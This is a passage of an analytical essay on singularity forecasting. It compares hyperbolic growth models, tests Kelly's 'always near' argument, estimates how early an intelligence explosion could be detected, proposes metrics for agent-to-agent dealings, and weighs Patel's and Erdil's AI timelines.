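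Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, still gives 2047 as the median year. He takes infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable, not literally. When he extended a related model to include natural resources that growth depletes, a collapse followed the explosion.

### Too few cases

Hanson's forecast is based on only two past jumps, one 60-fold and the other 250-fold. If the next jump comes from the same distribution, each of the three is equally likely to be the middle one, so the chance that the next jump lies between 60-fold and 250-fold is only one in three.

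The oldest cases, life and language, also provide almost no evidence about how often transitions happen. Only a species with language can ask how often life leads to language, so it will find one success in its own past however rare such successes are. Writing and industry are different, because people would still have existed if neither had appeared. Some societies never developed writing, including most of the American societies in Shin and colleagues' sample, which never grew large enough to need it. A forecaster needs failures like these to estimate a rate, but Hanson, Benzon and Korotayev all work only from changes that took place.

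### Is the singularity always near?

Kevin Kelly argues in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay he wrote some 20 years ago and has since reposted on The Technium, that a singularity looks close from any point on an exponential curve. On an ordinary graph, the curve seems to shoot upwards at the right-hand edge, wherever that edge is. Kelly writes that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn Kurzweil's chart in 1800, it would have shown a singularity in 1800.

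For exponential growth this is correct, because every doubling takes the same time and nothing on the curve distinguishes one date from another. On a hyperbola of the kind Korotayev uses, each doubling takes half as long as the last:

| Year of the forecast | Next doubling of an exponential | Next doubling of a hyperbola | Date at which the hyperbola becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1829 | 50 years | 100 years | 2029 |
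| 1929 | 50 years | 50 years | 2029 |
| 1979 | 50 years | 25 years | 2029 |

Forecasters in all three years would have predicted 2029, which was far off for the first of them. This gives a test for any predicted singularity. If the date stays the same as new data come in, the growth may be hyperbolic, but if the date gets later as time passes, Kelly is right.

Benzon's series fails the test by construction. The economic data do better, at least according to Slate Star Codex Abridged's *1960*, which reports that the trend in doubling times pointed to the early twenty-first century throughout history, give or take a century or two. More recently, the projected date has moved later. Hanson's hyperbola became infinite in 2004, while Roodman's, which uses about 20 more years of data, becomes infinite in 2047. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison isn't clean, but Kelly would predict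 this kind of delay, with the date receding by 43 years in two decades.

Kelly also claims that nobody can see a transition from within. He imagines people around a campfire 100,000 years ago. One of them notices that they are all talking, and the others have no idea what he means. The arrival of language may well have gone unnoticed like this. But Roodman's check suggests that by 1870 someone with good enough records could have noticed that growth had departed from its earlier trend, though nobody then had estimates going back to 10,000 BC.

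Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, work out how soon an observer could detect an intelligence explosion. In their model, improvements to AI arrive at random, and each makes the next one likely to come sooner. The observer has to decide whether improvements are arriving at a steady rate or an increasing one. The number of improvements needed is approximately

*n* = (12*z*²)^(1/3) × *ℓ*^(−2/3)

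where *z* depends on how often the observer is willing to be wrong (1.645 for 5% of the time) and *ℓ* is roughly the proportion by which each improvement raises the rate of arrival. With the paper's illustrative values, the explosion comes after about 17 months on average, and the formula gives:

| Size of each improvement | *ℓ* | Improvements needed | Average time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0039 | About 130 | 6½ months |
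| 10% | 0.037 | About 29 | 11 months |

So the observer would have six to ten months' warning. This observer knows the original rate and sees every improvement as it happens, while real observers see a mixture of papers, product releases and rumours. Even the ideal observer could not predict the date exactly, because with 10% improvements the standard deviation is about 14% of the expected time left, whether that is a year or a week. Kelly's second claim is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it may describe what most people would experience.

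### What to measure

Someone who accepts Good's account should watch AI research itself, starting with how much of it AI does. Li and colleagues report that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human researchers. This ratio measures activity, and the agents may have spent much of that time on work that people would not have bothered to do.

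The other quantity to watch is the return on research effort. Chan and colleagues, whose estimates Li and colleagues use, put the benefit of extra labour at 1.40, so doubling the workforce makes research 2^1.40 ≈ 2.6 times as fast. They put the difficulty of finding new ideas at 1.01, so each doubling of software quality makes the next percentage gain about twice as hard. If AI does all the research, the outcome depends on the difference between these two numbers, 0.39. Each doubling of quality then makes progress 2^0.39 ≈ 1.31 times as fast. In the earlier equation for self-improvement, this means *p* = 1.39, and growth is hyperbolic. But if doubling the workforce only doubled the pace of research, the difference would be −0.01 and there would be no explosion. The estimates come from before AI did most of the research, so a forecaster would want them updated every few months.

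Li and colleagues show that if putting new software to use takes a fixed time, however short, their model never reaches infinity, although it still grows faster than any exponential. Some of that delay is technical, but some comes from testing, approval and retraining staff, so institutions can slow an explosion even if they don't help cause it.

The organisational definition directs attention to dealings between agents. No standard statistics exist for these, but three shares would be a reasonable start:

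- *Contracts.* The share, by value, that agents negotiate and conclude with other agents without a person approving the terms.
- *Decisions.* The share of loans, hirings, purchases and official rulings in which one agent makes the decision, another checks it, and no person reviews it unless somebody complains.
- *Conventions.* The share of new technical standards, contract terms and ways of dividing up work that began among agents and that others then adopted.

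The third is the hardest to count and probably the most informative. Programs have traded shares with one another for decades, but under rules that people wrote, so agents that made their own rules would be something new.

Hanson's point about journals applies here. A small share that doubles every year deserves more attention than a large one that has stopped growing. If one contract in a thousand were between agents and that share doubled annually, it would pass half in nine years. For the first five or six years, it would hardly be noticeable in the economy as a whole.

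A singularity also requires some old regularity to fail, so high figures alone would not be enough. One candidate is the rule that an organisation can take on only as many commitments as its staff can keep track of. The timing of model releases might help to identify the cause of the change. If dealings between agents keep spreading for months while the models stay the same, better coordination is the likelier explanation. A jump in dealings with each release would instead suggest that better models are the cause.

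### Patel and Erdil

The best-known forecasts of late 2026 concern ability and automation. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within about two years and the top experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he had thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away or more, but rapid progress in mathematics did a lot to change his mind. The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious two weeks later, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

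Neither forecast is based on past transitions, so it means little that Erdil's date of 2040 falls within Roodman's range of 2031 to 2063. Patel relies partly on mathematics, which is evidence of ability but not of high returns to AI research.

Neither date is a forecast of an organisational transition. That could come earlier, because agents don't have to surpass every expert to take over most routine contracts, or later, because courts and regulators may insist on human approval long after agents are good enough to work without it. The difference between Patel's and Erdil's dates still matters for telling the two definitions apart. Erdil's median would leave more than a decade to see whether institutions change before automation is complete, but Patel's timetable may leave only three or four years, with the models improving the whole time.
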